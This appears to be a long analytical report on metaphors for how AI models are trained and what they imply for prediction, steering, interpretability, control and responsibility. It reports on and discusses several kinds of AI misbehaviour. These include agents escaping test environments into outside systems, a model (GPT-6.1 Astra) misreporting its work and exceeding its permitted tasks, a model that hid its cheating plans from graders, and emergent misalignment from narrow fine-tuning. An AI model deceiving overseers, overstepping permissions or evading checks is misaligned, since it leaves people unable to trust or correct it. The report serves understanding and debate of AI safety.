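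Later work has also reduced the share of cases that scoring rules can explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until pre-training loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes mixed results in predicting a model's performance. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, and also predicted its pass rate on some problems in a programming test. But on a task about judging whether a bet had been wise, earlier models had got worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 abruptly reversed that trend.

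### What the starting values change

*PolyPythias*, the comparison of repeated training runs described earlier, found that small models mostly turn out alike whatever their random starting values. But an older experiment shows that models that perform alike on ordinary tests can still behave differently in unfamiliar situations. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen took one pre-trained language model and trained it further a hundred times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random choices in this second stage. All hundred copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second.

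A developer who had looked only at the ordinary test would have called the hundred models interchangeable. The model tested, BERT, is tiny by current standards, so those percentages can't be assumed to hold for a modern system. But the pattern matters to policymakers because developers measure average performance on familiar material, and accidents tend to happen when the material is unfamiliar.

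Rosie Zhao and colleagues connected random starts to the dispute about sudden abilities in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They found that on some synthetic tasks, a model tends to learn the skill either well or hardly at all, and a larger model has better odds of learning it. Someone who trains one model at each size may therefore see a leap in ability even though the odds rise gradually. The breeding metaphor fits this rather well, since a breeder can state the odds for a litter with some confidence and still be surprised by a particular puppy. The finding also suggests a limit on forecasting that no choice of scoring rule can remove, because companies can't afford to train their largest models a hundred times to measure the odds.

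### Steering, with side effects

Developers can steer models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gave versions of GPT-3 further training on human demonstrations and ratings. Human judges preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion. The success of this post-training is hard to reconcile with taking "grown" to mean that a company has no control over the model it gets.

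Training a model on one narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones, as Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, by giving it a short extra round of training on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples discussed ethics, politics or AI. The team then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions. A later version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as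 half of cases for the worst-affected model.

The most informative part of the experiment is a control in which the training examples contained the same kind of flawed code, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the flawed code alone wasn't responsible. The misbehaviour also depended on what the example implied about the assistant who wrote the code. This result fits the metaphor of teaching better than those of gardening or bridge engineering, which have no equivalent to the way pupils learn something about acceptable conduct from a lesson along with its official content.

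*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, mentions a survey taken before the result was published, in which experts found it highly unexpected. Turner's team reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The models, some as small as half a billion weights, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. AI safety researchers had already borrowed the term "model organism" from biology for a model that they deliberately give a fault in order to study it, as geneticists do with fruit flies.

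The misbehaviour turned out to be easy to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal pattern associated with a toxic character and could turn the misbehaviour up or down by adjusting it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored normal behaviour. This fits Karpathy's ghosts better than Musk's demon, which its summoner fails to control. The narrow training seems to have brought out a type of character that the model had learned from human writing, and the researchers were able to reverse the effect.

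In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) have since steered open-weight models more precisely, by adjusting individual neurons, the small computing units inside a network. They chose the neurons based on what made them fire and what they added to the output. This required no extra training and worked about as well as steering methods that do. The same neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and the test cases included emergent misalignment. A comparison with the original models showed that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had already acquired in pre-training, which may help explain why the side effects occur.

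In "unlearning", developers try to make a model forget dangerous material. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity rather than remove it. A developer can therefore change a model's output without removing the underlying knowledge. The comparison with engineering fits poorly here, because engineers who take a part out of an engine usually know that it is gone.

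Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, is more pessimistic about steering in general. Goodfire's *intentional design* compares training to open-loop control, in which an operator fixes the settings in advance and can't correct the process as it runs, like an oven with a timer and no thermostat. It concedes that scaling analyses help at the large scale but claims that developers can't steer during training itself. That claim is too strong, since the Olmo team chose among parallel runs, and Beck describes teams that watch for trouble and restart from a snapshot. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells a remedy. But the complaint is fair when limited to precision, because developers can stop a run whose scores look wrong but have few established ways to see which mechanism is forming while it forms.

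### Explaining one answer at a time

For years the main obstacle to explaining neural networks was that single neurons seemed to make no sense. Amodei recalls that when his team first looked inside language models, a few neurons stood for recognisable words or concepts, but the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network in which they could fully explain this. When a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, it can store several unrelated concepts in each neuron, provided they rarely come up together. Researchers call this superposition.

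Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons make only three pairs, but a hundred make 4,950. A researcher who looks at neuron 1 alone sees it fire for both cats and chairs. The usual remedy was to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find the meaningful combinations, which researchers call features. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

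Anthropic's best-known attempt to use such features is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues. They traced how features influence one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answers a single prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas, and these together with "capital" lead to "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model had already activated candidates for its final rhyme. Ameisen, who discussed the work on O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, thinks this might surprise people who have heard that such models only predict one token at a time.

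The best example for judging metaphors in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, then combines the two. Nobody programmed this method or taught it to the model. When asked how it got 95, the model instead describes carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. That description comes from human explanations of arithmetic, which is a good reason not to accept a model's description of itself as an explanation of how it works.

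The method gave the researchers what they considered useful insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful trace leaves out part of the calculation, so this doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of the model. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. A month later, Amodei acknowledged that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of what he expected to be millions.

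Ameisen says that models are "almost grown" and that his team studies them much as one might study a mouse, switching parts off to see what stops working. His comparison describes the research well. There would be little reason to study a spreadsheet this way, since its formulas can be read directly. But the feature-based approach produced uneven results. Astral Codex Ten describes a slump in 2024 and 2025, when different teams mapped the same model and got different maps, features that had seemed clearly defined turned out to be vague, and attempts at practical uses such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods.

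### Cammarata's claim that the neurons were readable all along

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that the field was wrong to give up on neurons. He thinks that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce, and that they can study most neurons directly.

His clearest evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron. When he and others first studied its last layer, they could interpret almost none of the neurons. He has since retrained the model with later, ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and data the same, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smallest, he says, neurons became broader, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car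 where a larger network had several specialised ones. If networks packed unrelated things into the same neuron when they ran short of neurons, the smallest versions should have done this the most.

For language models, he proposes that apparently mixed neurons are often cases of "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect one thing and then related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who looked only at the finished neuron would see what looks like an arbitrary mixture. The growth metaphor was of some scientific use here because it suggested looking at the order in which a neuron acquired its meanings.

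However, in the famous example, Cammarata didn't need to watch the neuron develop. By his own account, he realised that the cat-and-car neuron detects V-shapes after looking for a few seconds at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on October 30 to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V-shape in common. The essay claims that neurons are readable and that their history is what makes them readable, but there is better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

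The headline figure comes from Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative directions of a neuron's output) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. His 2023 project at OpenAI had counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, but the blogger Zvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Since the model hadn't changed, the increase must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both. Cammarata warns that the exact share depends on what counts as a single thing.

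Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer numbers in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied another Qwen model and had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, a second AI model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because almost any description of a neuron for Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based only on its description. For strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have repaired. They also acknowledge that some neurons combine several meanings.

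Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the loss, a measure of average error, by only 2.9%. They call the effects on the model's abilities modest. Hoffmann's formula gives a rough comparison, although it comes from different models and different text. It predicts that the losses of Chinchilla and Gopher also differ by 2.9%, and those two models scored more than seven points apart on the multiple-choice exam. A small rise in loss can therefore accompany a drop in ability that users would notice.

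Support has since come from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but its output makes sense. An earlier automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John.

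Critics accept much of this but doubt that it amounts to understanding. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, and he thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Hindustan Times reports his deeper worry that researchers might understand each neuron but miss what several do together. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to News Room America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

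Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts neurons with one describable job and Hilton is talking about how the whole network works. Someone could label nearly every component on a circuit board and still not know why the radio hums. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers originally wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, and notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs. Accurate labels for neurons on ordinary text are a real advance, and probably a necessary one, but developers can't yet use them to predict which of a hundred similar models will fail on the doctor and lawyer example.

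### Where growth misdescribes training

Cammarata could do this work because a neural network differs from a living thing in ways that make it much easier to study.

- Besides reading the weights, researchers can record every activation as the model runs. The newsletter Hyperdimensional contrasts this with most of the natural sciences, where getting the information is itself a major obstacle.
- A gardener can take a cutting, but the cutting only has the same genes and will grow into a different shape, whereas an exact copy of a model keeps everything that the original learned.
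- From one saved copy, developers can continue training twice, changing a single ingredient. Amodei's bacterial colony is a better comparison than his plant here, since biologists can freeze bacteria and revive them years later.
- Developers can repeat a run with the same data, order and starting values. Large clusters may still introduce tiny differences in rounding unless engineers prevent it, but no farmer can have the same summer again.
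- The network doesn't get bigger. All 32 billion weights of the larger Olmo model existed before training began, with random values, and there were still 32 billion at the end. A seedling adds cells, while training only changes numbers that are already there.
- Nothing in the network feeds itself or builds its own body. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on whether it would be wrong to unplug a machine that seems sentient, point out that computers need energy and must get rid of waste as organisms do. The difference they stress is that an organism uses its energy to maintain itself. Their wider argument depends on a contested view of consciousness, but this part doesn't, because technicians replace the chips in a data centre and a tree replaces its own leaves.

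The method of change also differs. In training, one calculation uses the overall error to determine which way to move every weight. Plant growth and breeding involve no such calculation. In breeding, variations arise without regard to the goal, and the breeder keeps the better ones. Teaching is closer in this one respect because teachers correct mistakes, but they cannot directly adjust each connection in a pupil's brain.

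Trott observes that, even in the best case, researchers generally can't be certain they have correctly identified what a circuit does. The table compares the main metaphors on that question and the other two.

| Metaphor | Predicting | Steering | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grown | Good for surprising abilities; poor for average error, unless the hearer thinks of farm yields | Good for influence through conditions; leaves out exact copies, resets and direct edits | Good for how researchers have to investigate; wrong if it implies that the parts are hidden |
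| Engineered | Good for average error and for choosing size and data; poor for behaviour in unfamiliar situations | Good for deliberate, tested changes; overstates precision, as emergent misalignment shows | Poor, because nobody has a design to consult |
| Taught | Poor for average error; good for lessons that spread beyond their subject | Good for demonstrations, ratings and the control with the security class | Partly good, because a teacher can't see how a pupil thinks; but researchers can look inside a model |
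| Bred | Good for differences between runs | Good for choosing among finished runs; misses the calculated correction of each weight | Good for usefulness without understanding; no help with mechanisms |
| Summoned | Poor for average error; some use for unexpected characters | Good for the toxic persona; wrong if it implies that nobody can reverse the change | Little help, apart from pointing to human writing as the source |
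| Assembled from copies | Poor for abilities that go beyond the stored text | Partly good for knowledge that survives "unlearning"; poor for the broad effects of narrow training | Poor for calculation, such as the two-path addition |

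## From how AI is made to whether it can be controlled

Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit, draw a larger conclusion from the word "grown" than anyone else. When Mounk interviewed Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he picked out "AI is grown rather than built" as one of its key premises. The book's conclusion is that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely result is that everybody dies. The book doesn't number the steps in between, but a fair reconstruction would be:

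1. Engineers don't write a model's weights. They run gradient descent, which finds them.
2. Therefore nobody understands how the finished model produces its behaviour.
3. Training rewards good behaviour, and many different inner motives can produce the same good behaviour. Therefore nobody can predict what a model will pursue once it is far more capable and its circumstances are new.
4. A superhuman AI that pursued something its makers didn't intend could defeat their attempts to correct it, and they would get no second try.
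5. Therefore nobody can safely control a superhuman AI made by anything like present methods.

The first premise is a fact. *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's companion site, makes the same point by contrasting AIs with "traditional handcrafted software".

The second premise is close to true today, but it doesn't follow from the first. Nobody wrote the weight in the one-weight program at the start of this report, yet anyone can understand that program. Large models are opaque partly because nobody designed them, but also because they are huge and tangled. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that this opacity is permanent. The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers "Probably" to the question of whether intelligence is understandable in principle. For today's AIs, the answer in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* is "No." They had some reason to be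 blunt. They report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models, and that researchers at the leading companies flatly contradicted this claim.

The third premise is part fact and part analogy. Models that pass the same test can differ inside, as the hundred copies of BERT did on the doctor and lawyer sentences. The claim about the goals a far more capable model would have rests mainly on a comparison with evolution. The fourth premise is a forecast about power, and it does not depend on whether models are grown.

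In the review *More Was Possible*, Collier complained that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that it offers parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. They run a company that aims to automate human work, so they have an interest in the answer, but their complaint is fair about the third premise.

### The comparison with evolution

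Natural selection "trained" human ancestors on a single score called inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves through its own offspring and its relatives'. People ended up wanting sweet food and sex, which went along with a high score at the time, rather than the score itself. Once they were clever enough, they invented ice cream and contraception, which let them satisfy those desires without raising the score. Yudkowsky and Soares make this comparison in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", and they expect gradient descent to go wrong in the same way.

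Soares had put the point more carefully in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). People who use contraception can understand genetic fitness, but they don't care about it. He therefore expects an advanced AI to know what humans want and thinks the hard part is getting it to care, so a model's ability to discuss ethics sensibly is weak evidence that it is safe.

Sceptics doubt that any of this is evidence about AI. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue on this dispute, one character makes a face at the audience when the other's promised empirical evidence turns out to be evolution again. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes this objection in detail. The sharp left turn is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities increase suddenly and the methods that kept it under control stop working. People who expect such a turn point out that human abilities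 increased in the same way, very quickly by evolutionary standards.

Pope replies that human capabilities jumped for a reason peculiar to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies. Evolution makes one small update per generation, while a brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of that learning, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Human capabilities grew quickly once people could pass on more of what they learned. AI developers have no similar loss to recover, because they don't run a learner for a billion steps, delete it and carry only a slight adjustment over to the next one.

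Pope compares the argument to a warning that cars tend to explode, based on the record of a company that used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from that company. He allows that AI could still advance very fast, for example if AIs start doing AI research, but he thinks people could run experiments on that process as it happened.

He also denies that contraception shows a trained system misbehaving in a new environment. Someone who uses it today grew up in the modern world and learned from modern rewards, so in machine-learning terms that person is a new training run. This is a good point, but the comparison with evolution still supports a smaller lesson. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness as a stand-in for nourishment, and many sweet foods now aren't nourishing. Developers also use stand-ins, such as whether an answer passes an automatic check, and these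 can fail in the same way. But people can see this problem without the comparison, and can't use the comparison to estimate how often the problem will occur or how bad it will be.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman defends the comparison mathematically. He argues that, under some simplifying assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the slope of fitness, much as the change in a weight follows the slope of the loss. If he is right, evolution and gradient descent change traits and weights in similar ways. But that doesn't settle the third premise, which is about the kind of motives each process produces.

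### What it means to adjust every weight

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They contrast training with raising a child. Parents can only reward, punish and set an example, and children sometimes rebel and do the opposite, whereas developers can calculate how to change every weight in a model to improve its behaviour. Belrose and Pope argue that if a model were secretly planning to kill its makers, gradient descent would tend to remove the plan, because the circuitry behind it could be used to improve the model's score instead.

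They summed this up by calling AIs "white boxes", which led Soares to answer that having the weights is very different from understanding them. Pope replied under *Quick takes* that Soares had missed the point entirely, because the claim was about steering a model and holds even if the developer has no idea how it works. On that reading, the argument is against the step from the second premise to the conclusion, since people may not need to understand a model to control it.

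Suppose the one-weight program has a second input, z, which is 1 when nobody is checking the answer and 0 when somebody is. The output is now wx + bz, and the target is still 3x. Every training example is checked, so z is always 0 during training. The slope of the squared error with respect to b is 2(wx + bz − 3x)z, which is also 0, so gradient descent never changes b. If b started at 5, the trained program turns 2 into 6 when somebody is checking and into 11 when nobody is.

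Belrose and Pope could fairly reply that real training doesn't leave parts idle like this. Many developers also use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and would gradually erase b. The toy program shows only that access to every weight gives no control over behaviour that the training examples never trigger, unless something else in training affects it. How often real models contain something like b is an empirical question.

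Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He thinks the most powerful future systems may keep learning as they work, as people do, and people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. Developers test a language model by resetting it and trying again, but if a system's weights change when it reads the news, earlier test results may no longer apply. Belrose replied in a comment on the essay that the argument for easy control doesn't depend on language models. She wrote that it holds as long as developers align the system by adjusting its weights directly, and that they can include continued learning in their tests.

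Byrnes added that even an easy technique protects nobody if people don't use it, and he expects some people to build ruthless systems on purpose. Descriptions of how AI is trained are not evidence for or against this claim, because it is about what people will do.

### Breeders, farmers and boilers

Breeders had reliable results long before they understood genes. By the 1930s they could predict the outcome of selection with a formula, R = h²S. S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the share of that advantage that offspring inherit, and R is the gain in the next generation. If a flock's fleeces average 4 kg, the chosen parents' fleeces average 5 kg and h² is 0.4, the lambs should grow up to have fleeces averaging about 4.4 kg. Breeders can estimate h² by comparing relatives, without knowing what a gene is.

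*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter, compares training AI to breeding dogs. People chose the conditions dogs lived in and the behaviour they rewarded, as developers choose data and rewards, whereas no one directed natural selection. Dogs ended up with lower baseline stress hormones than wolves, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay argues that gradient descent should work even better, because it corrects each weight while a breeder has to wait for lucky variation. It also acknowledges that the analogy is only partly reassuring, since a superintelligent dog might decide to replace humans with more devoted owners.

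Breeding also has side effects. For decades dairy farmers selected cows mainly for milk, and the cows became less fertile. Breeders could correct this without knowing the mechanism, but they first had to notice that fertility was falling. Fertility began to recover after they measured it and added it to their selection criteria.

Soares answers all evidence of this kind with an analogy in *Quick takes*. He imagines someone who has trained squirrels to reproduce well and reports that they are doing great. He argues that the squirrels' failure to invent birth control is almost no evidence of what they would do if they were smarter. He is right that good behaviour in a weak system doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a strong one. But his argument also weakens the evidence for his own side, because it implies that we can't learn much about a superintelligence from today's disobedient models either.

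People ran steam engines before they had thermodynamics, as LeCun reminded Rahimi. They did so partly by controlling the engines from outside. A safety valve releases steam above a set pressure, whatever caused it. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to burst boilers and find out what made them fail. Similar controls for AI would include limits on what a model can access and tests that try to make it misbehave.

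Soares accepts that people could work out how to align AI given time and experiments, but he doubts they will have the time. He expects that as people learn how models work, they will find out how to make them more powerful before they find out how to make them safe. He also notes that first theories tend to fail in new conditions, as Newton's mechanics did at very high energies. People can usually develop a better theory after seeing the first one fail, but he thinks a superhuman AI wouldn't allow that.

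The two sides agree that people can manage some things they don't understand, but disagree about whether the first serious failure would be survivable. A boiler explosion killed the people nearby, and everyone else could learn from it. Whether an AI failure would be like that depends on the fourth premise and can't be inferred from the word "grown".

### Positions that start from society

Two other groups start with what happens to a model after it is made. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose inventions that spread over decades. They predict that control will stay "primarily in the hands of people and organizations", and that controlling AI will become a growing share of people's work. Most of the controls they describe are outside the model, such as monitoring, restricted permissions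 and fail-safes. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to failures. They present their view as a median forecast, without probabilities.

The events of 2026 have tested that forecast. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated test environments and into Hugging Face, Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, among others. Outside controls failed repeatedly at a company with strong reasons to maintain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that these were accidents, that people stopped them, and that the remedy is better containment. That answer is reasonable so far, but their prediction holds only if people can still recover from such failures as the agents improve.

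In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans go further and reject the picture of a model as an intelligent agent. They group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that other people have gathered. On this view there is no agent that could escape, and control means building institutions around the technology, as societies did with editors and libel law for print. The comparison with print doesn't account for AI systems that take actions, such as harvesting credentials. The comparison with markets fits better, because a market can crash without any trader wanting it to, and governments have had to learn to halt trading without understanding every trade.

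### Why a fault in a model isn't a bug

People who distrust the plant metaphor often turn to engineering metaphors instead, which can mislead them in the other direction. If an aeroplane pitched left in unusually thin air, Byrnes writes, its designers could probably explain why fairly quickly, and the people who maintain the Linux kernel can often explain its odd behaviour in minutes. But if a language model reliably answers "apple" where one might expect "banana", he thinks a satisfying explanation might take decades. Interpretability has improved since he wrote that in 2023, and one commenter already thought decades too pessimistic, but the contrast still holds for most behaviour.

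A programmer patches a bug by changing a few lines and rerunning the failed test. Retraining a model alters many weights at once and can change seemingly unrelated behavior, as emergent misalignment showed. If the retrained model passes the test it failed, this also proves less than it would for ordinary software, because the model may have learned only to handle that kind of test.

Some older engineering practices suit models better than patching does. A lift has brakes that grip the rails if the cable snaps, and engineers can design these brakes without predicting why it will snap. Calling a model "engineered" causes trouble when people take the word to mean that its faults have been found and fixed.

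### One deceptive model, seen through each metaphor

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes giving a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). "Deceptive" here describes the false reports, and whether the model had anything like an intention to mislead remains an open question.

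Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had got better at complex tasks and at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the job is finished. This detail matters more for choosing a metaphor. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

| Metaphor | What it would have led one to expect | What it suggests doing next |
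|---|---|---|
| Grown | Surprises, of no particular kind | Study the finished model, then change the conditions and grow another |
| Engineered | A model that meets its specification, apart from a few separate defects | Find the faulty part, repair it and repeat the tests |
| Taught | Habits that match what graders really rewarded | Reward honest reports of failure, and check work when the model has no sign that anyone will |
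| Bred | Gains in the selected trait, with possible losses in others | Add honesty and restraint to the selection criteria and compare several candidates |
| Summoned | A character from human writing, perhaps a bad one | Identify the character and suppress it, or, on Musk's version, stop summoning |
| Assembled from copies | Echoes of the excuses and cover-ups in human text | Remove or rebalance that text |

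The breeding metaphor does best on the first column. A breeder who had selected strongly for persistence would have checked what else had changed, much as dairy farmers learned to check fertility. The engineering metaphor does worst because it implies that the fault is separate from the product's good qualities, while Jain's remark suggests that the persistence users want may be closely connected to the overreach they don't want. But any of the six metaphors can be made to fit the result afterwards, and nobody is on record as having used one to predict it.

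OpenAI's plans fit more than one metaphor. Engadget reports that the company will look for the root cause, as an engineer would. It will keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, whereas a grower who blamed the seed would use a different one. It will also use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, which is closest to teaching.

The teaching metaphor also helps show a risk in that last step. A pupil punished for admitting mistakes may learn to stop admitting them, and a model may learn something similar, because graders can reward or penalise only what they can see. In a 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat on coding tasks. It often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans.

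Narayanan and Kapoor would see little in the Astra case to change their view that deception is an engineering problem, which developers should address in testing and after release. Here a test found the deception, and the company held the model back. They would tell OpenAI to restrict the permissions of whatever it releases next. The view of Farrell and his colleagues suggests keeping independent records of what agents do, so that nobody has to rely on the model's own account. Yudkowsky and Soares would tell OpenAI to stop, and would add that fixing this model proves little about whether the same repair would work on a much smarter one.

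### What follows from the literal statement

Under McDermott's G0034 test, the literal meaning of "grown" is that an automatic procedure set the model's weights so that it scored well on examples and checks that people chose. It also means that nobody specified the resulting mechanisms or can yet fully explain them.

Several practical conclusions follow from that sentence without the plant metaphor. Developers can't certify a model by reviewing its design, so they have to test the finished model. A model that scores well on familiar cases may still behave badly on unfamiliar ones. After correcting a model, developers should test it widely again, including for behaviour they weren't trying to change. While doubts remain, they should limit what the model can access, because those limits don't depend on understanding it.

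The literal statement doesn't imply that a model's behaviour is unpredictable in general, that its workings will never be understood, or that it has drives of its own and will resist correction. The claim that a superhuman AI would escape control depends on further premises about how capable it would be, what goals it would pursue, and whether people could recover from a first failure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for those premises, but someone could accept them and still believe that AI is entirely engineered.

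"Engineered" can also be replaced with a literal description: people chose the data, the rewards and the tests, and they decide whether to release the result. They can therefore withhold a model, restore an earlier copy or train it again, as OpenAI's decision about Astra showed, but they can't necessarily find a fault and remove it without changing anything else.

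## From how AI is made to who is responsible

Developers can decide whether to release a model even when they can't explain it. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether control over that decision is enough to make developers responsible for the harm the model does. In the best-known argument that it isn't, *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) claimed that people who make learning machines lose the control that blame requires, and that the programmer has changed from a coder into a creator of "software organisms".

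### Matthias's argument

One of Matthias's examples is an office tower lift that learns from its passengers' movements. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable expense. Matthias thinks blaming the manufacturer would be unjust, and he argues for this in five steps.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives.
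2. An ordinary machine comes with a manual, written or understood, that tells the operator what it will do. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame falls on its maker.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, and if it runs on a neural network, nobody can read what it has learned. Neither maker nor operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
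4. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so even a perfectly careful maker could not remove all its mistakes.
5. Therefore nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be responsible for them.

Matthias called these cases the responsibility gap. He thought society could not do without such machines, and he wanted moral practice and legislation to change to deal with the gap. He did not offer it as an excuse. Nearly twenty years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

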